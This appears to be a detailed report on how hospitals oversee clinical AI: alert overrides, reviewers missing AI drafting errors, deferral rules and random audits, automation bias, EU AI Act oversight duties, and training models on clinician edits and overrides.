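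A high override rate alone does not show that the alerts are bad or that the doctors are careless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The alerts were about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. A doctor who dismissed every irrelevant alert and no others would have overridden about 93% of the 382.

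In other cases, most of the overrides are mistakes. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, one of the studies in the review, covers 4,120 alerts about drugs and kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of them. The researchers examined 289 of the overrides and judged only 29.4% appropriate. The first hospital should remove or refine alerts, while the second needs to find out why doctors dismiss good ones. Fatigue may be part of the reason, since the 40 prescribers who saw the most kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among the others. But those 40 may also have had different patients.

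Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone the range was 0% to 95%, so a hospital cannot safely use another hospital's figure. Doctors most often explained their overrides by writing that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Poly and colleagues point out that nothing confirms the monitoring happened.

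Inappropriate overrides seem to be dangerous. In one ICU study in the review, assessors found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The true difference may be smaller if the assessors knew which patients had come to harm, because knowing could have made them judge those overrides more harshly.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an override in acute care as a one-off event with little context and no follow-up. Because the log alone contains so little, a hospital should have clinicians check a sample of both accepted and overridden alerts against the patients' records. Poly and colleagues recommend interrupting doctors only for serious risks and showing minor warnings, such as those about drugs the patient has already tolerated, without requiring a response.

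### What physicians miss in emergency discharge summaries

With AI-written documents, the greater danger is that clinicians approve too much. Emergency physicians often sign discharge summaries while other patients wait. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 patients in a children's emergency department to have either a conventional template-based document or one drafted by a language model. The analysis included 117 of them, 58 with AI drafts.

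Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. An invented finding probably stands out to someone who has just examined the child, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can read like ordinary medical prose. A hospital that judged the reviews by counting edits would have thought the doctors were attentive and missed this weakness. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the final records to find the errors that remain.

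None of the 117 final records contained an error that the assessors considered seriously consequential. This is reassuring about the errors that doctors missed, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could be as high as about 5%.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians wrote notes for 50 cases both with and without AI drafts. Their median writing time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds with the drafts. An audit found one invented passage in the drafts, describing a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All the physicians except the least experienced one removed it. The audit also found six omissions. The physicians left out the same item in 58% of the notes they wrote for those cases without drafts, so most of the missing details were probably unimportant.

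Serious omissions would be a greater concern, because they are as easy to overlook here as in the notes of AI scribes. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* suggests giving physicians access to the source notes so that they can verify a summary. It may also help to tell them where errors are most likely. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found that GPT-4, now long out of date, left out relevant information in 47% of summaries and invented information in 42%. The omissions were mostly in the history and physical examination, and the inventions mostly in the treatment plan. Newer models may make errors in other sections, so a hospital would need to find out where its own system makes them.

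### When to ask for feedback

Clinicians can give feedback at the bedside, at the end of a shift or in a later case review. Few, if any, experiments seem to compare the three directly, so the table below is based on reasoning about the work. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was.

| | At the bedside | End of shift | Later case review |
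|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Seconds to minutes | Hours | Days to months |
| Recall | Fresh, including details that nobody wrote down | Good for unusual cases, but similar patients blur together | Mostly limited to the record |
| Hindsight bias | Low | Moderate, since some results are back | High, unless the review hides the outcome |
| Effort | Brief, but interrupts care | A few minutes, when the clinician is tired | Long, but easier to schedule |
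| Best suited to | Stopping or changing an action | Explaining an override | Training labels, alert rules and disputed cases |

When a decision could harm the patient within minutes, such as whether to give a dose now, the clinician has to make it at the bedside. The software should ask for little beyond the choice the clinician already has to make, whether to accept, change or reject the advice. Research projects can ask for more. In the protocol for *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the treating physician completes a structured form for every AI-written discharge document, rating its quality and sorting any errors into seven categories. This should produce detailed feedback from someone who knows the patient, but a crowded emergency department could hardly do it for every document.

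The end of a shift is a better time to ask why a clinician changed or rejected advice. The clinician who wanted to give fluids before a vasopressor could explain this in a sentence, and the hospital would know that the disagreement was about timing. A short list of the day's most important overrides is enough. The hospital should set aside paid time during the shift for this, or the feedback will become unpaid overtime.

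Later review suits questions that require long reading or several experts, such as when weaning began or whether an alert fires too often. To limit hindsight bias, reviewers should first see only the information available when the clinician had to decide. Sivaraman and colleagues did this by showing each patient's data only up to the moment of the decision. The doctors who labeled weaning by working backward from the removal of the tube had information that no bedside clinician has. That is acceptable for marking when weaning took place, but unfair for judging whether someone should have started it sooner.

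Reviewers need to know how a case ended to answer some questions, such as whether a warning came early enough to help. They can first record what they would have done, then learn the outcome and answer these questions.

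## Deciding which live outputs an expert must review

A hospital that cannot spare experts to check every output needs a safe rule for choosing which ones they review, even when the work is not urgent. The table compares four policies: reviewing every output, reviewing those where an error would do the most harm, having the AI defer low-confidence cases to experts, and reviewing a random sample. It uses the earlier example of 400 draft replies a day at 90 seconds per review. The shares in the table are assumptions.

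| Policy | Drafts reviewed per day | Expert hours | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 400 | 10.0 | Errors that a hurried reviewer overlooks |
| Review by risk (drafts about symptoms or drugs) | 120 | 3.0 | Errors in drafts that looked harmless |
| Defer uncertain cases (the 10% the AI is least sure of) | 40 | 1.0 | Errors the AI makes confidently |
| Review a random sample (5%) | 20 | 0.5 | Most individual errors, since 95% of drafts go out unseen |

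Reviewing every output makes sense for a new system, because nobody yet knows its error rate. A team can instead select outputs by risk, using fixed rules such as sending a clinician every draft that mentions a dose or chest pain. These rules are easy to explain and don't depend on the AI's estimate of its own reliability, but they fail when the danger is somewhere unexpected, such as in the last line of a message about moving an appointment, where the patient mentions that they have stopped taking their blood thinner.

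Reviewing a random sample of outputs protects few patients directly, but of the policies that require less expert review, it is the only one that measures how often the system is wrong overall. A hospital that no longer reviews every output therefore needs a random sample as well as a rule for picking out dangerous or doubtful cases.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest test of reduced expert review comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

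*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's results. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%, from 2,000 readings per 1,000 women to roughly 1,100.

Fewer readings could have meant more missed cancers. Many missed cancers later appear as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. This 12% difference could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

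These results support removing the second reader from most examinations, but not removing both readers, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. Radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's scores, and its marks on suspicious areas in the higher-scoring examinations, so the trial cannot separate the effect of fewer readings from that of the AI's help. The trial tested one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

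Breast screening also has an advantage over much clinical work because later diagnoses reveal many of the missed cancers. A hospital that sends patients AI-drafted replies has no equivalent record of bad advice, so it has to find the errors itself.

### Learning to defer

The Swedish trial used a fixed cutoff on the AI's score. A more general method, which researchers have studied as "learning to defer" since 2018, uses past cases to learn when an expert would do better than the AI. It doesn't defer every case the AI is uncertain about, because some are just as hard for the expert.

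For a given case, let a be the chance that the AI is wrong, e the chance that the expert is wrong, and L the harm an error would cause. Let c be the cost of a review, including the expert's time and the harm from any delay. The software should defer the case if:

L × (a − e) > c

The left-hand side is the harm the review is expected to prevent. The table gives invented figures for four draft replies, with harm measured in arbitrary points.

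| Draft reply about | AI wrong (a) | Expert wrong (e) | Harm of an error (L) | Harm prevented by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic opening hours | 10% | 2% | 1 | 0.08 |
| An unclear photo of a rash | 40% | 35% | 10 | 0.5 |
| A drug dose | 5% | 1% | 50 | 2.0 |
| Chest pain | 3% | 1% | 200 | 4.0 |

If each review deducts 0.3 points, the software should send every case except the one about opening hours to an expert. A rule based only on the AI's uncertainty would instead rank the rash first, although an expert can hardly do better from the same photo, and chest pain last.

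If the expert has time for only two of the four reviews, the software should choose the two that prevent the most harm, which are those about chest pain and the drug dose. The rash is still worth reviewing by the original rule, but reviewing it would displace a more valuable case. In effect, limited capacity raises the threshold for a review from 0.3 points to 0.5, the value of the best case left out.

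If some reviews take longer than others, the software should compare the harm prevented per minute. A chest pain review that took 10 minutes would prevent 0.4 points per minute, while a dose review that took 2 minutes would prevent 1 point per minute. On these figures, five dose reviews would take as long as one chest pain review and prevent more harm. Many hospitals would still want a fixed rule that a clinician reads every message about chest pain, since a small mistake in estimating L or a could reverse the ranking.

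A live system must also select cases for expert review as they arrive, without information about the rest of the day's cases. A hospital can use data from recent weeks to set a threshold that sends experts the right number of cases on average, but on a busy day too many will exceed it. Raising the threshold during the shift keeps the queue short, though a patient may then miss a review they would have received on a quieter day. If a case can't safely wait for review, it is better to have staff handle it without the AI than to send the output unchecked.

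The method also requires expert work before it can save any. To estimate e, a hospital needs experts' answers to past cases and reliable correct answers to compare them with. Experts differ, so an average estimate may be wrong for the clinician on duty. The hospital should also estimate e under realistic conditions, since someone checking a draft between patients will probably make more mistakes than someone labeling cases in a quiet room.

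### How random audits find confident errors

Any deferral rule can fail if the AI is confident and wrong. Suppose a hospital's AI system produces 1,000 outputs a day and defers the 100 it is least sure of to experts, who find and correct 20 errors. The other 900 outputs contain 18 errors (2%) that nobody sees. If a software update then triples the number of confident errors to 54, the experts still find about 20 errors a day, so the hospital's records don't show the change.

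Retraining on the experts' corrections may not help either, because the corrections come from cases where the model already had low confidence and include none of its confident mistakes.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which was running in hundreds of US hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently, shows how long such failures can last. Sánchez reports that, in a check of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians who reviewed every alert could have noticed the false alarms, but they could not have counted the missed patients, because the model raised no alert for them.

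A random audit fixes this by having experts review randomly chosen cases, including those the system would have handled alone. The hospital in the example could audit 30 of the 900 confident outputs each day. Ten days of audits would give 300 reviews, which would contain about 6 errors if done before the update and about 18 if done after it. The first count is consistent with an error rate between roughly 1% and 4%, and the second with a rate between roughly 4% and 9%, so the hospital would have good evidence that the error rate had risen.

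The audit also helps estimate the overall error rate. Six errors in 300 audited cases imply about 18 among the 900 confident outputs. Adding the 20 errors in the deferred cases gives 38 per 1,000, or 3.8%. Pooling all the reviewed cases without this adjustment would overstate the rate, because errors are far more common in the deferred cases and experts review all of those but only a third of the confident outputs.

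The software should choose the audited cases, since clinicians who choose their own tend to pick interesting or easy ones. It can choose more cases from categories where errors are more dangerous, as long as it records each case's chance of selection so that analysts can correct for the uneven sampling. The audit must also cover cases where the AI system did nothing, such as patients for whom it raised no alarm.

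### How many error-free reviews are enough

Serious errors are usually rare, so a small audit will often find none. To see how much reassurance this provides, suppose the true rate of serious errors is p. The chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit, known as the upper 95% bound, is the p for which this chance equals 5%:

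p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When experts find no errors in 100 reviews, the formula gives an upper limit of 2.95% on the error rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of finding no errors in 100 reviews would be less than 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives a good approximation of this limit.

| Reviews with no serious error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
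| 299 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that the rate of serious errors is below 1% takes 299 reviews without a serious error. It takes 473 reviews if the audit finds one serious error and 628 if it finds two. The team should fix the size of the audit in advance. If it keeps extending the audit until the result looks acceptable, it will approve unsafe systems more than 5% of the time.

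These figures help in judging a pilot in Utah, where an AI from Nolla Health has been issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit since October 2026. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions after they take effect until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

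If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A 3% rate would be far too high for many drugs, but it may be acceptable to start reviewing prescriptions after the fact if the treatments are relatively mild and a physician can still stop them. After 500 patients without a serious error, the upper bound would be 0.6%. The pilot's design is sensible because it limits what the AI can prescribe and collects evidence before each reduction in oversight.

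The bound applies only to patients like those already reviewed. If 50 of the 500 were under 16, the upper bound for that age group would be 5.8% even with a clean record. Early patients may also differ from later ones. If the company replaces the model, the count should start again.

The weekly sample has to be large enough to detect a problem in reasonable time. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the rate of serious errors has risen to 2%, it would take eight weeks to have at least a 95% chance of seeing even one. By then a busy service might have treated thousands of patients. The sample should grow with the number of prescriptions and with the harm an error could do.

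### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

All of these calculations assume that reviewers recognize every error in the outputs they review. Experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often miss errors, at least when they are shown the AI's answer.

Sánchez reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

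No patient depended on these ratings, and real systems make far fewer errors, so the figures may not apply to everyday screening. But they do show how much a weak reviewer could undermine an audit. If auditors catch every error and find none in 500 reviews, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%. If they catch only 45.5% of errors, the bound rises to 1.3%. If they catch 19.8%, it rises to 3.0%, the same as if someone who catches every error had found none in 100 reviews.

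The absence of a suggestion can mislead reviewers too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors notice when a system starts to fail. The 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI advice. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, then reduced its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

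Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards noticing the AI getting worse. When the researchers asked directly whether the AI had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Even in the first block, participants were less accurate with the AI's help than the AI was alone, so some must have rejected correct advice.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers often recommend this to protect against automation bias, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

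The experiment was artificial. Participants had no patient to examine, the AI deteriorated unusually fast, and in the last block the researchers paired each sound with the wrong image as an extra clue, which could have confused participants as well as warned them. But real failures are often subtler, and real doctors have more distractions.

The experiment suggests that independent answers are better used to measure the AI's performance. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's advice did not become less accurate in those first answers as the AI failed, but many then changed correct answers to match it. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two options, so every correct first answer contradicted it. Software that compared first answers with the AI's advice could have revealed the failure, which most participants missed. Hospitals should therefore have auditors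 answer before seeing the AI's output, and should save those answers to compare with it.

Hospitals should also combine results across reviewers. If an AI's error rate rises from 2% to 6%, a clinician who checks 10 outputs a day will go from seeing an error about once a week to seeing one about every two days, and may not think the change matters. Across 40 such clinicians, the daily count rises from 8 to 24. These counts assume that reviewers spot the errors. A hospital can test this by adding a few known mistakes to the audit, but it must put them in copies of old cases so that none can reach a patient.

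These experiments mean that the expert's error rate in deferral depends partly on the AI. If a reviewer accepts nearly every wrong answer the AI gives, e is close to a, and the review prevents almost no harm no matter how long it takes. A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers see the same wrong suggestion than if they judge the case independently.

### What European law requires

The current text of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The system must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias.

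Article 14 does not require an expert to approve every medical output. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and even then with exceptions. Otherwise, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This appears to let the hospital combine risk rules, deferral and audits if it can show that the combination works.

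Hospitals have duties of their own under Article 26. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, explain that a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who must check an AI's advice but may not overrule it would not meet this standard. A physician with no time set aside for the reviews arguably wouldn't meet it either.

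Awareness of automation bias probably won't do much to prevent it. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training about AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address system design and context of use, which also cause the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many cases a clinician must check in an hour.

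Article 14 does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in technical standards and national enforcement bodies among its reasons for changing the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, the rules take effect in two steps:

- On 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients.
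- On 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices.

Older guidance can therefore give the wrong dates. Dennstädt and colleagues, for example, still give August 2026. The later date will matter most to hospitals. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them before sale.

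The requirements for medical devices could still change. Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission has proposed applying the AI Act to these devices only to a limited extent and handling most AI requirements through the device laws. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on reforming those laws.

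### When to restore fuller review

Before they reduce expert review, while nobody yet depends on the saved hours, hospitals should decide what would make them restore fuller review. Few seem to publish such plans. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI, none of which reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Some of the hospitals may still have had one.

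The triggers below follow from the failures described so far. Sánchez also proposes override rates and audits of unassisted performance as safety indicators, but notes that nobody has yet validated them for this purpose.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A serious error reaches a patient, or nearly does | Review every output of that type until the team has found and fixed the cause |
| Audit errors exceed a limit set in advance | Review all outputs in the affected categories |
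| The vendor changes the model, or the hospital changes its instructions or data format | Test silently or review everything, and restart the count of error-free cases |
| Guidelines change, or a new group of patients arrives | Review all affected cases |
| The share of deferred cases rises or falls sharply | Audit more of the cases that the AI handles alone |
| Overrides become much rarer or more common | Have experts judge a sample without seeing the AI's output |
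| Auditors miss too many planted errors | Use independent first answers, and do not rely on recent clean audits |
| Audits fall behind schedule | Reduce the number of cases the AI handles alone |

A fall in deferrals may look like progress, but it can also mean that the AI has become overconfident.

The limit for minor errors should allow for chance. Suppose a hospital audits 300 drafts a month and accepts an error rate of 1%, or an average of three errors a month. If it restored full review whenever it found four or more errors in a month, it would do so in about a third of months even if the error rate hadn't changed. If it required eight or more, it would have a false alarm in only about 1% of months. It would still detect a rise to 3% within one month about two-thirds of the time, and within two months about 90% of the time.

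Restoring review also requires enough staff to do it. A hospital that has cut its reviews of draft replies from 10 hours a day to 1 cannot easily find staff for the other 9 hours at short notice. If it has no reserve, it should stop using the drafts and have clinicians write the replies themselves, which is possible only if they can still do so without help.

That ability may decline. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. Before their centers introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Changes in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Still, audits in which experts judge cases before seeing the AI's output would give them regular practice and show the hospital whether they could take over.

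## Learning from the corrections clinicians already make

Clinicians accept, change or reject each output they see, whatever share of outputs the hospital sends for review. Software can record each choice as a preference comparison, with almost no extra effort from the clinician. If clinicians edit 80 draft replies a day, the hospital collects 20,000 comparisons in 250 working days. Physicians in the *ProMedical* project, by contrast, needed about half an hour for each formal comparison.

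However, clinicians make these choices to treat a patient or answer a message. The log records what they did but rarely why, and the reason often determines what a model should learn.

### Why an edit is more informative than a rejection

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft reply suggested that the drug might require her to adjust her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

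The physician's edit supplies a better reply to train on, whereas a rejection alone could only have been used to make the draft less likely. Singh and colleagues point out that a change to treatment advice also shows how close the advice was and in which direction to move it. For example, a clinician who cuts a recommended dose from 10 mg to 5 mg accepts the drug but wants less of it.

A rejection is nearly as useful if the software links it to what the clinician did next for the same patient. Without that link, the record shows what the clinician rejected but not what they chose instead. An acceptance shows at most that the advice was better than what the clinician would have done without it, and the software has to estimate what that would have been.

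### How much clinicians would edit draft replies

Seegmiller and colleagues estimated how much editing AI drafts need without asking anyone to edit them. They compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. An AI judge took the clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match count as additions, and whatever remains of the draft counts as deletions. The judge agreed with human annotators about whether there was a match in 96% of test cases. The score for a draft is:

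Score = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + additions + deletions)

The best commercial model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its instructions included the list of themes that clinicians helped draw up. The best small model trained with DPO scored 0.25. Both models are now old. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the scores as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

That sounds better than it is, because the comparison is with deleting the whole draft and then writing the reply. Gemini's drafts covered 43% of the clinician's reply, and 20% of the drafts' content matched it. For example, if the clinician wants to send 7 sentences and the draft has 15, of which 3 match, the clinician has to delete 12 sentences and write 4, or 16 changes. Deleting all 15 and writing all 7 would take 22 changes, so editing the draft takes 27% fewer. But a clinician with no draft would only have to write 7 sentences,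 so the draft saves time only if reading it and deleting 12 sentences is quicker than writing the 3 that match.

In Dartmouth's account, Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if clinicians edit less than 30% of it. The team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

Drafts that need this much editing produce plenty of training data, but some of it reflects clinicians' personal habits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 28 heavy editors, 13.5% of the clinicians studied, removed on average about eight times as many everyday terms as the moderate editors who made up the majority.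 If every changed word counts equally, a few people's style will dominate the training. A hospital can prevent this by limiting how much each clinician contributes.

### Experiments that train on edits

Misra and colleagues compared ways of learning from edits, using a language model in place of the user. The simulated user had a hidden list of style preferences and edited emails and summaries that a small model had drafted. A thorough editor enforced every preference, while a partial editor enforced only some each time. After training on 10,000 edited emails or 20,000 edited summaries, the small model wrote 200 new drafts for the thorough editor. The table shows how much editing these drafts needed relative to their length, so lower is better.

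| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor's data | Summaries, partial editor's data | Emails, thorough editor's data | Emails, partial editor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the final text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and final text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation barely improved the summaries when the editor had fixed only some of the faults, because the final text was still flawed. Busy clinicians probably edit this way too, correcting what could harm the patient and leaving awkward sentences alone. A combination of methods worked far better for summaries, but DPO alone did at least as well for emails, so a hospital would have to test the methods on its own task.

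Edits can also improve a system without retraining it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) uses them to infer a written description of the user's preferences, which guides later drafts. A clinician could read and correct this description, which is impossible with a change to a model's weights.

Jeong and colleagues addressed the problem of clinicians adding facts that the model never had. Real edited notes are not public, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 revise AI-written hospital summaries to match what clinicians had recorded for 5,821 admissions. One model's score for factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5 after training on all the edits.

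To fix this, they split each revision into separate edits, checked each edit against the patient's earlier notes, and undid the unsupported ones before training. Models trained on the filtered edits kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for 10 admissions. They judged the summaries less well supported than the original model's in 8 admissions after training on unfiltered edits, but at least as well supported in 9 after training on filtered edits.

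The filter was an AI model. In the cases checked for one of the drafting models, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the notes supported an edit. It agreed with them only 52% of the time about whether an edit reflected personal taste, so its judgments about taste are much less reliable. Hospitals that want to filter edits this way must save everything the drafting model was given, the draft, and the final text.

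### Five kinds of override

Treatment advice is harder to learn from than text, because a clinician may decline it for reasons unrelated to its quality. Singh and colleagues propose sorting overrides into five kinds. Most of their examples involve SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that reduce the risk of hospital admission in heart failure.

| Kind of override | Example | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a medicine, but the chart does not show it | The patient information the system receives |
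| Judgment | An experienced internist rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward model |
| Workflow | The clinician has no time to explain the drug today and will do it next week | Nothing, and leave the case out of training |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's record of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug and refers the patient instead | The estimate of the clinician's skill, perhaps with an offer of help |

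Only a judgment override is direct evidence that the advice was wrong. Clinicians do not label their overrides, so the software must infer the kind of override from the action they chose, their past overrides, their colleagues' choices and any reasons they recorded. Singh and colleagues recommend that the software assign a probability to each kind, since many overrides fit more than one.

### How a model can unlearn good advice

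Suppose an AI system correctly recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor, and 35 of 50 clinicians override it and refer the patient to a cardiologist. Singh and colleagues use these totals to illustrate the danger, but the split by experience below is invented.

| Clinicians | Accept | Override | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with little practice in using the drug | 0 | 32 | 0% |
| 18 others | 15 | 3 | 83% |
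| All 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |

A standard Bradley-Terry model uses only the overall acceptance rate. A rate of 30% gives the drug a reward of ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85 relative to referral. The system therefore learns to recommend referral, even though the 18 clinicians who know the drug mostly agree with the advice to use it and the other 32 need help to follow that advice. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

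Their solution is to make each choice count according to the clinician's skill in that area of medicine, κ, which runs from 0 to 1. If d is the reward of the recommended action minus that of the alternative, then:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

β measures how closely a clinician's choices follow the rewards. When β is near zero, the choices are almost random and reveal little. Training also multiplies each choice's contribution by β. Suppose β₀ is 0.2, β₁ is 0.8, and κ is 0.2 for the 32 clinicians and 1 for the others. Then β is 0.36 for the 32 clinicians and 1 for the others. The best-fitting d is about +0.85, so the system keeps recommending the drug.

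The result depends on the constants. If β were 0.7 for the 32 clinicians, d would be negative again. The formula also represents a lack of skill as randomness. It implies that even the least skilled clinician will accept sound advice at least half the time, yet all 32 declined. Clinicians who avoid an unfamiliar drug do so consistently, and giving their choices less weight only partly corrects for this. Singh and colleagues also give less weight to overrides that look like capability overrides, but the software first has to detect them.

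Estimating skill is harder still. The method rates clinicians as more skilled when the reward model predicts their choices well. If the reward model has already learned from the majority that referral is better, the method will rate the 32 who refer as more skilled than the 15 who accept. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and would base the first estimates on credentials and experience. They would also reject a finished model if the actions it scores highest are associated with worse patient outcomes. But clinicians may refer their sickest patients, who would do worse anyway, so this check needs careful causal analysis.

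Once a system wrongly stops giving a recommendation, clinicians can no longer accept it, so the data that could correct the mistake stop arriving. Override rates may even fall, which makes the system look as if it has improved. A hospital should therefore track which recommendations have become rarer and test some of them again on past cases.

The paper reports no validation of any of this. Its authors work for Altitude, which developed the framework while deploying such a system, and they write that validation is under way. Hospitals can act on the main warning without adopting the model. Before letting overrides change a recommendation, they can compare acceptance rates between clinicians who often prescribe the drug and those who rarely do.

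### Acceptance without reading

Skill weights do not solve the problem of clinicians who approve nearly everything. Suppose a careful clinician accepts 90% of sound recommendations and 20% of unsound ones. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the recommendation is sound by 90/20 = 4.5. An acceptance from a clinician who accepts 95% of both leaves the odds unchanged, but a simple training method would count both acceptances equally.

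*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that, of the notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% unchanged, and some of these may have gone unread. A hospital can exclude suspiciously quick approvals from the training data and plant errors to estimate how often each clinician accepts bad advice.

An unused draft is just as ambiguous. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Counting those drafts as rejections would teach the model to avoid replies that may have been good.

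### Missing reasons and payment

Even a visible edit can have several explanations. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced text in AI-drafted notes, they added hedging words, such as "possible" or "likely", more often than they removed them. The drafts may have overstated the evidence, or the clinicians may have been protecting themselves legally. In either case, a model trained on the edits would hedge more.

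Some of the reasons for clinicians' corrections are easy to give the model once someone has identified them. The ophthalmologists in Sharma and colleagues' study often edited generic answers to fit local practice and what their patients expected. Giving the model the clinic's rules would probably fix many such cases sooner than training it on thousands of edits.

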